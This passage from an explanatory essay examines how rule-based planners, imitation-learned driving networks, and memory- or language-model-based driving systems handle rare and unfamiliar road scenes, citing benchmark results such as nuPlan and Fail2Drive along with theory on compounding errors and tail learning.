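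The exceptions also affect each other. If a crossing guard lowers her paddle beside a permanent stop sign, the car should ignore the paddle but still obey the sign, so the engineer has to attach the exception to one sign and not to the whole junction. If a road worker at the same junction turns his sign to "slow", the engineer has to decide whether that overrides the permanent sign. At the end of his shift, the worker carries his sign back to his truck with the "stop" side facing traffic. Because he is holding it, the first exception makes the car wait for him to turn it to "slow", which he never does. Four exceptions make 6 pairs to check and 20 make 190, not counting scenes in which three or more apply at once.

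A driving instructor would probably give a much shorter rule for temporary signs: stop if someone in charge of the traffic is using the sign to stop you. This rule gives the right answer for the cardboard sign and the worker walking to his truck, but it only helps a learner who can already tell who is in charge and what they are doing with the sign. As with Autor's chair, what matters is the sign's purpose, and the engineer adds exceptions to try to capture that purpose through things a camera can detect. Stuart Dreyfus's novices can start from written rules because they already have this understanding.

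### How a rule-based planner works

Modern rule-based planners avoid part of this problem, because scoring many possible paths saves their engineers from writing a separate rule for every manoeuvre. A well-known example is PDM-Closed, a planner that Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built from a car-following formula more than twenty years old. It plans as follows:

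1. It finds the lanes that lead to the destination on a map and takes their centre line as the route.
2. It predicts that every other road user will keep their present speed and direction.
3. It generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions: on the centre line, a metre to its left and a metre to its right. The formula keeps a safe gap to any vehicle ahead.
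4. It simulates four seconds of driving along each path.
5. It scores the paths and picks the best. If even that path would lead to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard instead.

The score has roughly this form:

score = (no collision × stays on the road × makes progress) × (weighted sum of safety margin, progress, speed, direction and comfort)

The terms in the first bracket multiply everything else, so a path that would hit another vehicle scores zero, however smooth it is. The weights in the second bracket determine which of the remaining paths is chosen.

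This gives PDM-Closed some ability to handle things no one anticipated. A fallen tree and a dropped sofa are both objects to avoid, so neither needs its own rule. This doesn't help with the volunteer holding the stop sign, because no term in the score covers what a person beside the road is signalling. An engineer could add one, but would then need the categories in the table.

### What the nuPlan results show

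Researchers often compare planners on nuPlan, a simulator with 1,300 hours of recorded human driving from four cities. Each test starts from a recorded scene and lasts 15 seconds. The planner controls one car and receives a score from 0 to 100 for avoiding collisions, making progress, obeying the speed limit and driving comfortably. In non-reactive tests, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. In reactive tests, they follow a simple rule-based driver model.

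The simulator gives the planner the exact position of everything and an accurate map, so no planner can fail by mistaking a backpack for a sign. The results therefore cover only the choice of path, assuming perfect perception.

On Val14, a set of 1,118 ordinary scenes, Dauner and colleagues found that the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 92 with reactive traffic, against 72 for the best learned planner they tried. This surprised them, because researchers commonly justify learned planners by saying that rules generalize badly. Driving in ordinary scenes also took little foresight, since PDM-Closed still scored 86 when the researchers removed its prediction of other road users' movements.

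PDM-Closed's lead is less impressive because it rates its candidate paths by nearly the same formula that nuPlan uses to score the result. The simulated traffic may also have helped. Dauner and colleagues themselves describe the reactive vehicles as unrealistically passive, and when *nuPlan-R* (2025) tested planners against a different simulation of reactive traffic, the rule-based planners' scores fell and the learned planners' rose.

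Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the hard set, Test14-hard, in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*. They ran PDM-Closed on 100 scenes of each of 14 types and kept the 20 of each type on which it did worst. "Hard" therefore means hard for PDM-Closed, and a low score for it is partly a result of the selection.

*RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) uses this set to test RAD, a rule-based planner that extends PDM-Closed. PDM-Closed chooses its route once, at the start, and never changes lanes. RAD searches for a new route at every step and also considers neighbouring lanes, including those with oncoming traffic. It gives credit for getting closer to the destination and, if it detects that the way is blocked, reduces the penalties for leaving the lane or driving on the wrong side of the road.

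| | Ordinary scenes (Val14) | Hard scenes (Test14-hard) |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, reactive traffic | 92 | 75 |
| RAD, reactive traffic | 92 | 81 |
| Replayed human drive, reactive traffic | 80 | 69 |
| Replayed human drive, non-reactive traffic | 94 | 86 |

The human scores need careful interpretation because they come from replaying a driver's recorded path, not from a person driving in the simulator. With non-reactive traffic, the replay does well because all the other vehicles are also repeating the recording. With reactive traffic, the other vehicles depart from their recorded paths, and the replay presumably scores lower because it can't respond to them.

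Ghosh and colleagues compare the planners with the human score of 86 and conclude that RAD halves the gap between PDM-Closed and human driving. But the 86 appears to come from non-reactive traffic and the planners' scores from reactive traffic. When all are scored in reactive traffic, both planners beat the human replay. Neither comparison measures how well a person who could see and respond to the traffic would have driven.

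The difference between the two planners is more informative because it comes from matching tests. RAD scored about five points higher on the hard scenes and no lower on the ordinary ones. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many supposedly hard scenes required only a lane change or a new route. These scenes stopped being edge cases once someone wrote the rules that PDM-Closed lacked.

The improvement was larger on InterPlan, a test that adds obstacles, extra road users and new destinations to nuPlan scenes. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) reports that PDM-Closed scored highest of the planners tested, with 42%. RAD later scored 72%. PDM-Closed got past a parked car in just one of ten overtaking scenes, the one without oncoming traffic. In one scene with jaywalkers, it avoided a collision by swerving around them at high speed.

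However, RAD relies on human examples as well as written rules. The rules only choose among candidate paths, and some of these, including swerves, come from a library of manoeuvres that Ghosh and colleagues extracted from recorded human driving. The researchers also doubt that better rules will handle scenes that depend on social norms or an unclear right of way.

### The case for rules

Ghosh and colleagues could trace PDM-Closed's failure to change its route to a single line of its published code:

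`create_new_proposals = self._iteration == 0`

This line makes the software generate new routes only at step zero, the start of the drive. The programmers had left themselves a note above it to find other conditions for replanning. An engineer who finds such a line knows why the car sat behind the parked vehicle and what to change, but a trained network has no such line to find.

Changes to rules are also easy to test one at a time. On a separate group of InterPlan scenes, RAD's score rose from 84 to 90 when the researchers added credit for approaching the destination, and then to 93 when they let it relax its rules at a blockage. A company can send such a correction to every car in its fleet without first collecting new examples. It still has to check the new rule against all the old ones, as the example of the crossing guard beside the permanent stop sign shows.

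Rules also allow some guarantees. If PDM-Closed's best path leads to a predicted collision within two seconds, it will brake, and anyone can confirm this by reading the code. But the guarantee is only as reliable as the prediction. PDM-Closed predicts that everyone will carry on as they are, so it predicts that a child standing at the kerb will stay there.

### If unsure, stop

No list of rules covers everything, so engineers can add a fallback rule that the car should stop when unsure. This is often good advice, as it was for the fire officer who ordered his crew out of the house before he knew what was wrong. But the car still has to judge the scene to work out whether it is unsure, where to stop and when to set off again.

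If the software classifies the road worker's sign as an ordinary stop sign with high confidence, the fallback is not triggered, and the car stops briefly and then drives on. Lowering the level of uncertainty that triggers a stop would catch more of these errors but would also cause more needless stops.

Where a car should stop depends on the situation. It is sensible to stop before a flooded dip, but not in the middle of it. A car that stops on a railway crossing or across the exit of a fire station makes things worse, and robotaxis have blocked roads by stopping when in difficulty. A list of places where a car must not stop would also need exceptions, because a car might have to stop on a railway crossing if a child were lying in front of it.

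Then the car has to decide how long to wait. PDM-Closed stops behind a parked car and cannot get going again. RAD can pull out into the oncoming lane when it detects a blockage, which is right if the vehicle ahead is a parked van. If the vehicle is the last in a queue that a road worker is holding back, the same manoeuvre could take the car into the oncoming traffic that the worker has just let through. A timer would not distinguish the two cases, because a queue at roadworks can easily stand still for longer than a driver would wait behind a parked van. *RoboTruckers* describes the general difficulty as knowing when rules should not be followed, and mentions accidents in which automated vehicles had followed them too closely. A person behind the van might look for a driver in the seat, brake lights, or a delivery worker walking away with a parcel, and each of those clues could become another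 rule.

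## What driving networks learn from examples, and how they fail on unseen cases

In imitation learning, engineers train a driving policy to copy the recorded actions of human drivers. The method is appealing because the recordings show all the clues that distinguish a parked van from one waiting at roadworks. A network trained on enough recordings might learn these clues without an engineer having to name them.

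### Learning by copying

The simplest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, turns driving into a prediction problem: given the scene, predict what the driver did next. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, describe doing this at Waymo with 5.6 million miles of manual driving. Their training works roughly like this:

1. The software picks a moment from a recorded drive and gives the network the previous five seconds. This includes the road layout, the traffic lights, and the position, size, heading and speed of nearby vehicles and people.
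2. The network predicts the next 11 seconds in 22 steps. At each step it assigns a probability to every movement on a fixed list, for eight road users at once.
3. The software looks up the movement that each road user really made and computes a loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to that movement. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 10% gives 2.30.
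4. The software works out how each of the network's internal numbers affected the loss, and changes each one slightly in the direction that would have lowered it.
5. It repeats this with more examples, drawn from a set of 541 million.

The training loss depends only on what drivers did, not on their reasons. If a driver waited because a worker was holding a stop sign, the recording shows that the car stayed still, and the network has to learn to predict that from something in the scene.

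### The network's own measure of likeness

The network converts each scene into a long list of numbers and predicts an action from that list, so scenes with nearly the same list get nearly the same prediction. Training makes the lists more similar for scenes that were followed by the same action and less similar for scenes that were followed by different ones. This is somewhat like the attention weights in the exemplar model, except that training, rather than a person, selects the features, based only on whether they help predict the recorded action.

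Networks and people can differ a great deal in which situations they treat as alike. In the Waymo study, the network receives each pedestrian as a box with a position, a heading and a speed, so a person holding a stop sign would be the same input as a person holding an umbrella in the same spot. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this loss of detail is one reason their networks' predictions fell short of perfect. Camera images could show the sign, but they would also show many other things that happen to coincide with the driver's action.

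The volunteer with the stop sign shows why more detail may not be enough. If every loose pole in the recordings comes with a vest, a network that relies on the vest will have as low a loss as one that relies on the pole. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) makes the general point that training statistics alone cannot separate a true cause from something that always accompanies it in the data. A human driver who has only seen loose poles with vests can still rely on knowing what a pole does, but a network trained only on driving has to learn that from driving data.

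### Small errors that add up

During training, the Waymo network predicts each step from people's recorded movements up to that point. Once it controls a car, it predicts from its own movements instead. If the car drifts slightly towards the kerb, it reaches a position that careful drivers rarely occupy, so the network has few examples to copy. Its next prediction is likely to be worse, which may take the car further from anything in the recordings.

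Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let *T* be the number of decisions in a drive and ε the chance that the policy chooses differently from the human in scenes from the human's own driving. If a bad step costs at most 1, the policy's total extra cost can be as high as

εT².

Ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second gives *T* = 100. With ε = 0.001, the chance of at least one error is about 10%. An early error could spoil up to 100 steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at worst about 10% of 100, or 10, which matches the formula. Some tasks do reach this worst case.

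Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. The policy drives, and a human expert records what they would have done in each situation it gets into. Engineers add these corrections to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat. The extra cost is then at most

uεT,

where *u* is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With *u* = 1 and the same ε, the total is 0.1 instead of 10. The two values of ε measure different things, however, because the second is the error rate in scenes the policy itself gets into. And if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the advantage disappears. Steering off a bridge is an example.

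Corrections are also hard to collect on a road, because a half-trained policy would have to be allowed to make dangerous mistakes, such as drifting towards a kerb, before a person could show how to recover. A policy can practise recovering without human corrections through self-play in a simulator, but then the simulator has to reproduce accurately what would happen on the road.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, are more optimistic about plain copying. They show that if the policy uses one network throughout the drive and is trained with the logarithmic loss described above, the number of recordings it needs can grow in proportion to *T* rather than *T*². Their proof assumes that the network can represent the expert exactly and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Human drivers vary, and for such experts Foster and colleagues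 find that the number can again grow in proportion to *T*² unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

Low error on expert recordings guarantees little about edge cases. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that it only shows that a policy matches the expert near the expert's paths. Situations missing from the recordings don't affect the measured error, however badly the policy would handle them.

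### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also fail because it learned to rely on something that merely accompanied the right action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network whose input images show both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking very well from the light alone, without using any information about pedestrians. When the network drives by itself, the light stays off because nobody has braked, so the network doesn't brake.

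De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in real tests as in the dashboard thought experiment. In the video game Pong, they printed the player's previous action in a corner of the screen. A network that could see it predicted the expert's moves better than one that couldn't, but played worse. They also reproduce results from an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, who trained two policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out human driving better than the one that didn't, but it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice the collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision figures varied widely between runs, so the difference in distance is more reliable.

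A car's recent motion should be useful for driving, but it also lets a network get a low loss by predicting more of the same, because people mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago. At a red light, the recorded car stays still for hundreds of moments and starts moving in only a few. A policy that has learned to stay stopped whenever it is stopped will match the recording nearly every time, but it may never start moving.

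Planners newer than the 2019 networks can still do well on standard comparisons with recorded driving while hardly using what is on the road. *CausalVAD* (2026) describes current planners that rely on the car's own motion history and do exceptionally well on these comparisons. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* adds that the usual error measures change little when researchers remove what the car perceives. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) treats such shortcuts as an open problem even for driving systems built on language models.

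Separating the causes of a driver's action from things that merely occur alongside them requires changing one without the other. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to work with any subset of its inputs, then either let different versions drive or asked an expert about the scenes where the versions disagreed. Both methods need information that is not in the original recordings. For the stop sign, the useful example would be one like the volunteer's, with a loose pole and no vest.

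### Cases missing from the data

Engineers could hope to record enough miles to include the volunteer, but this might work slowly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are a million kinds of unusual event and each happens once in a billion miles, so that one of them happens every 1,000 miles on average. After *N* miles of training data, the chance that a given kind has never come up is e^(−N/1 billion), which gives the following values.

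| Training miles | Kinds never seen | Average distance between events of an unseen kind |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 million (as in the Waymo study) | 994,000 | 1,006 miles |
| 100 million | 905,000 | 1,105 miles |
| 1 billion | 368,000 | 2,718 miles |
| 10 billion | 45 | 22 million miles |

The first 100 million miles barely help. The problem seems solved in the last row only because the illustration makes every kind equally common. Suppose there are also a billion kinds that each happen once in a trillion miles. Together they would also produce one event every 1,000 miles, but about 99% of these kinds would still be missing after 10 billion miles of training.

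As in Koopman's lottery, the missing events may be the ones that matter most. Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017), an extract from a book by the computer scientist Hector Levesque, gives the example of estimating the average of a trillion numbers by sampling. Most are tiny, but a thousand of them are around 100 trillion each. After a billion samples, the average seems to have settled at 10,000. The true average is 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from numbers that the sample is likely to miss. If each number were the harm done in one drive, a billion safe-looking drives would understate the average harm by a factor of ten.

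Recording an event once doesn't mean the network has learned it, either. Koopman warns that adding training data for a known problem may not fix it, and cites the attempt to train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

People learn from much less driving than networks do, since few drive even a million miles in their lives. Nearly every kind of unusual event is missing from their experience too, so missing cases alone cannot explain why networks fail where people cope. The difference must lie largely in how well people and networks apply what they learned from other cases.

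### What Fail2Drive changed, and what happened

Researchers often train and test driving policies on the same situations in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, so a high score may reflect memory. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests policies on unfamiliar situations, using 100 pairs of CARLA routes that average 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic goals. One uses a standard CARLA situation or an ordinary stretch of road, and the other introduces a single change that the policies did not train on.

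The 17 types of change fall into four groups. In the first, the car has to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle or a familiar one that has been rearranged, such as roadworks without their warning sign. In the second, it has to slow or stop for something that looks different, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a stop sign partly covered with snow. The third requires behaviour that is rare in CARLA's training data, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. In the fourth, the car should carry on as normal, for instance past roadworks in another lane.

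Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned policies three times each. The success rates below are the percentage of routes each policy completed successfully. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the success rate and CARLA's driving score, which also accounts for infractions.

| Policy | What it receives | Success, familiar routes | Success, changed routes | Relative drop in success | Relative drop in combined score |
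|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7% | 9.1% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0% | 17.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras, with a language model | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5% | 7.7% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8% | 15.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera, with a vision-language model | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6% | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar (laser distance measurements) | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2% | 16.5% |
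| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions from the simulator | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8% | 25.0% |

SimLingo's success rate fell by 24.3 percentage points, a relative drop of 30.6%. Averaged over all seven policies, the relative drop was 22.8% in success rate and 16.3% in the combined score.

For each group of changes, Gerstenecker and colleagues averaged results from only the four policies that drove well on familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. Their combined score fell by 53.6% where the car needed unfamiliar behaviour, about 34% where it had to steer around something, 7.2% where it had to slow or stop for something that looked different, and only about 4% where it should have carried on.

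The most striking failures came when a wall blocked the road. In four of five cases the wall carried a full-size photograph of a road, and in the fifth it was brick. The correct response was to stop and wait 60 seconds for the wall to disappear. All four policies fell from a combined score of around 100 to zero. SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the photograph and identified a car in it.

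The photograph can't fully explain the failures, because PlanT 2.0 uses no camera, and TransFuser++ did not react even though its lidar measured a solid surface. A score of zero also means that the policies failed at the brick wall, which SimLingo tried to avoid by changing lanes.

In another test, trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5%, even though the simulator gave it the exact position of every object. TransFuser++'s score fell by 26.7%. In one run, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle across its path and still planned to drive at full speed. A car could get past every obstacle in the training data, so the data contained no examples of waiting for an obstacle to go away.

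Both drops reflect the difficulty of the new task as well as its unfamiliarity, because the familiar half of each pair was an open road with nothing on it. The changes to the roadworks are a cleaner comparison, since the roadworks were still in the way each time. When the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0 fell from 100% to zero. When they removed the sign, TransFuser++ fell from 33% to zero. The policies had apparently learned to steer around the usual arrangement of cones and signs, which had always predicted a lane change.

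HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to respond properly to deer and zebras, which have long, visible legs, than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD sometimes drew its "pedestrian" box around the animal's legs. A person would see both a deer and a pig as animals that might move and that a car should not hit, but these policies treated them differently because only the deer was shaped somewhat like a pedestrian.

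Still, a fall of 7.2% in that group is small. Most of what the policies had learned about stopping for pedestrians, cars and signs carried over to things that looked different. Three of the four policies also handled the partly covered stop signs, and the fourth, SimLingo, usually detected them but stopped too far from the line.

A rule-based driver did much better, with its success rate falling only from 97% to 95.3%. This is weak evidence about rules in general, because the researchers had extended the driver's rules to handle these situations and the simulator gave it exact information. They included it mainly to show that the routes were solvable. The learned policies were research systems trained on CARLA's limited stock of objects, so their failures do not show how often a commercial robotaxi would make the same mistakes, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that they do.

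### Confident on an unfamiliar scene

A car can stop and ask for help only if it detects that something is wrong, but Koopman says machine learning tends to be overconfident when acting on edge cases.

Part of the reason is how a network produces probabilities. Suppose it has to choose between "go" and "wait". It computes a score for each, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%:

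chance of "go" = e^(go score) / (e^(go score) + e^(wait score)).

If the "go" score is 2 higher than the score for the other action, the chance of "go" is 88%, and if it is 6 higher, 99.8%. The gap measures how strongly the scene's features point towards one action, not whether the network ever trained on anything similar. A photograph of an empty road has many of the features that went with "go" in training, so it could produce as large a gap as a real empty road.

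In the exemplar model, a low total similarity to all memories is a separate sign that an input is unfamiliar. A network that outputs only probabilities has no such total, so engineers have to add another way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

A network can also have low confidence in a familiar situation because drivers handle it in different ways. If half the recorded drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a well-trained network will give each side a probability of about 50%, even with plenty of examples. A car that requested help whenever its probabilities were evenly split would do so in many ordinary scenes, and could still drive into the wall with high confidence.

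Koopman considers recognizing when to ask a huge technical challenge that is far from solved. A system that flags unusual inputs might catch a photograph of a road, because the lidar and camera readings conflict. It would have fewer signs to detect in the scene with the volunteer, which contains only familiar things.

### Does learning slow down in the tail?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that collecting more data will help less and less. The paper was published by Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and automated-driving systems. They start from the observation that most driving scenes are routine, and that in many of them several actions are acceptable but the recording contains only one.

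Each time the network trains on a rare scene, its internal numbers move a little in the right direction. If the scene makes up a fraction *p* of the training examples, then after *T* updates this signal has grown to about *pT*. Meanwhile the common scenes keep pushing the same numbers about. A driver went left this time and right the next, so the pushes cancel on average, but like a random walk they leave behind a disturbance of about √(T/d), where *d* is the number of dimensions in the input. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

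pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td).

The network learns the rare scene reliably only once this ratio is large enough, which takes roughly 1/(dp²) updates. A scene ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as many updates. The network also needs ten times as many encounters with the rarer scene, because there is more noise to overcome.

The training time needed to learn the whole tail depends on how quickly events become rarer along it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate that in a moderately heavy tail, training time grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is now the share of driving made up of scenes not yet learned. Cutting that share to a tenth of its value takes 10,000 times as much training. In a heavier tail, training time grows as 1/ε¹⁰, and the same reduction takes ten billion times as much.

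Their proof uses a very small artificial network. In its data, 90% of the examples are of one common type with two equally correct answers. Each rare example has a single correct answer, which can be chosen at random, so learning one rare case does not help predict the answer to another. This assumption matters because it rules out judging new cases by their resemblance to known ones. On real roads, however, a policy that has learned to steer around a fallen tree has learned something useful about a dropped sofa. Fail2Drive suggests that current policies make some use of such similarities, but less than people do.

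Engineers can also partly control *p*, the scene's share of the training examples. Once they have found a rare scene, they can show it to the network many times for each time it occurs on the road. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept that end-to-end learning can work and object only to relying on more data alone. Mobileye has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and the essay ends with a link to the company's own approach to the problem.

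### The case for scale

Waymo's researchers have evidence that more data and larger networks do keep helping. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 networks of different sizes, from 900,000 to 118 million internal numbers, and varied the amount of computation by a factor of more than a hundred. The best loss for a given amount of computation *C* closely followed

L(C) = aC^b + L∞,

where *b* is negative and L∞ is a floor that extra computation does not lower. They do not know whether the floor reflects how unpredictable people are or the limits of their data and inputs.

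To check whether a lower loss meant better driving, the researchers also ran the networks in a closed-loop test. Each network drove a given route for 30 seconds at a time, among recorded road users and simulated ones that could react, in scenes chosen to be interesting and varied. A run failed if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily with larger networks and more training.

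This responds to the worry about copying. Earlier comparisons, including that of Dauner and colleagues, had found that planners with low prediction error often drove badly. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that those comparisons mixed different designs, while theirs changed only the scale. At least in that study, prediction and driving improved together.

They also found that networks trained only on the movements of other road users could still predict the Waymo car's movements reasonably well. Ten miles of watching another vehicle were as useful for training as two or three miles of the Waymo car's own driving. A fleet can therefore learn from the unusual things that happen to the cars around it.

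A later study, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), found that the gains can level off sooner. It trained imitation policies on growing numbers of scenes and tested them on unseen ones in another simulator, GPUDrive. Collisions and departures from the road became less frequent, but the improvement approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes. The plateau could be due to the network or the simulator rather than a limit of imitation in general.

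Which scenes engineers add to the training data may matter more than how many they add. *OpenLongTail* (2026) converted ordinary single-camera videos into multi-camera training data and found that policies trained on it handled rare events better in simulation. The benefit depended on how closely the videos matched the kind of rare event being tested. The method is therefore more useful for events that engineers already know to look for than for kinds of events no one has thought of.

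### What average error shows about rare cases

Baniodeh and colleagues acknowledge that uneventful driving, such as going straight, dominates their data. A planner's average error on such data can fall even as its errors in rare cases grow. Suppose a planner's path is off by 1 metre in ordinary scenes and by 5 metres in the one scene in a thousand that is unusual. A new version reduces the error in ordinary scenes to 0.9 metres but doubles the error in the unusual one to 10 metres. The average error still falls by about 9%, from 1.004 metres to 0.909.

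Even an average over difficult scenes can mislead. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared each planner's path with the human driver's in 151 scenes from WOD-E2E, the set of unusual scenes that Waymo filtered from its driving logs. They checked whether the difference introduced a new threat, using a list of 32 kinds of threat based on California's driver handbook.

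| Planner | Average distance from the human's path over 5 seconds | Paths that added a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 metres | 65% |
| VMA | 2.46 metres | 53% |
| RAP | 2.62 metres | 51% |

The planner that stayed closest to the human's path added threats most often. Deviating by a metre towards a cyclist can be more dangerous than deviating by a metre towards an empty lane, but both count the same in the average. But the three averages are close together, and Sun and colleagues had to rebuild Poutine because its makers had not released it. They also counted poor-quality driving as a threat. For collision risks alone, the figures were 17% for Poutine and 9% for RAP.

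Within a single planner's results, larger distances from the human's path tended to go with more threats, especially over the longer five-second period. But distance was a poor guide to which planner was safer.

Falling average error is therefore good evidence that a network is getting better at the kinds of driving in its training data, and Waymo's closed-loop results suggest that the improvement extends to some difficult scenes. It is much weaker evidence that the network is getting better at handling kinds of event missing from the data. To measure that, researchers would have to exclude whole kinds of event from training, as Fail2Drive did, and repeat the test as the network and its data grow. Fail2Drive tested each policy at only one size. Baniodeh and colleagues varied the size but reported results by type of road user, not by how rare the scene was.

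## Driving systems that retrieve past cases or reason in words

People may handle an unfamiliar scene by remembering a similar one or by reasoning from general knowledge. Imitation learning has no separate step for either, so a network develops these abilities only as far as its training happens to produce them. Some engineers have tried to build in the steps directly. One approach stores past scenes with their outcomes and looks up the ones most like the present. The other adds a language model, trained mostly on text and pictures unrelated to driving, and makes it write out a reason before the car acts.

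### Looking up a similar case

*Interact, Instruct to Improve* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Actor-Reasoner, a system that negotiates with human drivers at intersections, roundabouts and merges. Its Reasoner is a language model that receives a description of the scene, estimates whether the other driver means to yield and how aggressive they are, and chooses an action. The language models the researchers timed took 1.8 to 10.2 seconds per decision, too slow for an intersection, so they ran the Reasoner beforehand in a simulator, against software drivers with different styles. They stored each scene with the reasoning and the action, and filtered out unsafe or inefficient behaviour.

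On the road, the Actor searches this memory while the language model is still working:

1. It opens the section of the memory that matches the language model's latest estimate of the other driver's style.
2. It computes a distance Σ w|x − y| between the present scene and each stored one, using positions, speeds and a measure of conflict such as the time left before a collision. It keeps the scenes below a set distance.
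3. It compares text descriptions of the remaining scenes with a description of the present one, and copies the action from the best match.

Step 2 calculates distance with the same sum as the exemplar model, but the Actor copies one case instead of weighing all of them, so a single misleading case can determine what the car does.

In simulation, the system succeeded in 100% of merges and 94% of intersection encounters. Fang and colleagues also tested it with human drivers at a site in Shanghai. In one encounter, the other car reached the intersection first and at a higher speed, so the system classified its driver as aggressive and displayed "I will be Slower". The other driver stopped and said aloud that they would be slower. The display then changed to "I will be Faster", and the automated car went first. The researchers had asked the drivers to speak their intentions, and the cars exchanged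 their positions by radio, so the automated car had to infer far less than it would on an ordinary street.

*XMind* (Guo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses memory more sparingly. Its language model, GPT-6 Astra, first picks one of five actions (change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on) based on the last three moments of traffic. The software searches its memory only if a nearby vehicle poses enough risk. It prompts the model to choose again only if the best match supports a different action.

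To create a memory, the software returns to a decisive moment in a simulated drive. After a crash, this is the last moment when some action could still have prevented it. The software tries every available action in four versions of the traffic and records which ones leave a way to avoid a collision over four seconds. Testing every action this way guards against false lessons like the one drivers learn when they pass parked cars too fast without an accident. It also resembles how Klein's fire officer pictured the harness rescue, except that the software tests the alternatives after the event.

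In a highway simulator, XMind completed between 83.3% and 93.3% of drives without a collision, depending on the traffic. That was 6 or 7 percentage points better than the next best system, or about six drives in ninety. The gain came from giving the language model recent history and a memory. In a separate test in the densest traffic, it succeeded in 50.0% of drives when it received only the present moment, 66.7% when it also received the two previous moments, and 83.3% when the memory was added.

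Guo and colleagues then took 231 dangerous events, such as sudden braking or a vehicle cutting in, from recordings of real traffic. At the critical moments, they compared the human driver's action with the system's choice and simulated the outcome of each. The system's memory held 30 cases, all from simulated drives.

| Recordings | Events | Reduction in peak risk against the human's action, no stored cases | Reduction with 30 stored cases |
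|---|---|---|---|
| highD | 86 | 1.68% | 3.64% |
| NGSIM | 107 | 7.43% | 9.12% |
| "Extreme" subset | 38 | 2.01% | 1.76% |

These figures do not show that XMind drives more safely than people. After the first action, the same simple driving programs take over in both cases, so whatever the person did next to stay safe does not count. The method used to judge the outcomes also selected the preferred actions in the memory. On the extreme subset, the memory made the results slightly worse because it prompted two lane changes and one switch from slowing down to carrying on.

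### Which features count as alike

Engineers who describe a scene in numbers must also choose the respects in which scenes count as similar. XMind represents traffic as a grid of four rows and three lanes, with a danger level from 0 to 2 in each cell. A missing lane gets a 2, the same as a very dangerous vehicle. This works for lane-change decisions because the car should not move into either. On straight roads the software also compares the mirror image of each memory, because its designers assumed that left and right make no difference there.

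How well XMind drives depends on how it measures similarity. In the densest traffic, with the same number of memories, it succeeded in 73.3% of drives when it searched by text description alone, 80.0% by the grid alone, and 83.3% by both.

Neither system's numerical data includes the volunteer with the stop sign. The Actor's distance covers the positions and speeds of vehicles, and XMind's grid covers vehicles and missing lanes, so the volunteer would not trigger a search. Engineers could add people and signs to the data, or rely on the text. But descriptions of a pedestrian with a hand on a pole fixed in the ground and a volunteer holding a loose one would use nearly the same words, so a comparison of the texts might well treat them as the same scene.

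When XMind finds no matching case, it keeps its first decision, just as it does when a memory agrees with that decision. It doesn't treat the lack of a match as a warning that the scene is unfamiliar, so it becomes no more cautious. Its memory helped most in the most familiar scenes, with success rising from 83.3% to 90.0% when the stored cases came from the same kind of traffic as the test.

### From a scene to a sentence to a path

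Engineers make a vision-language-action model by taking a network that has already learned to connect pictures with text, much of it from the web, and training it to drive. Web pages mention snowmen, torn paper bags and flocks of pigeons, so the network may have learned facts about them that driving recordings rarely contain.

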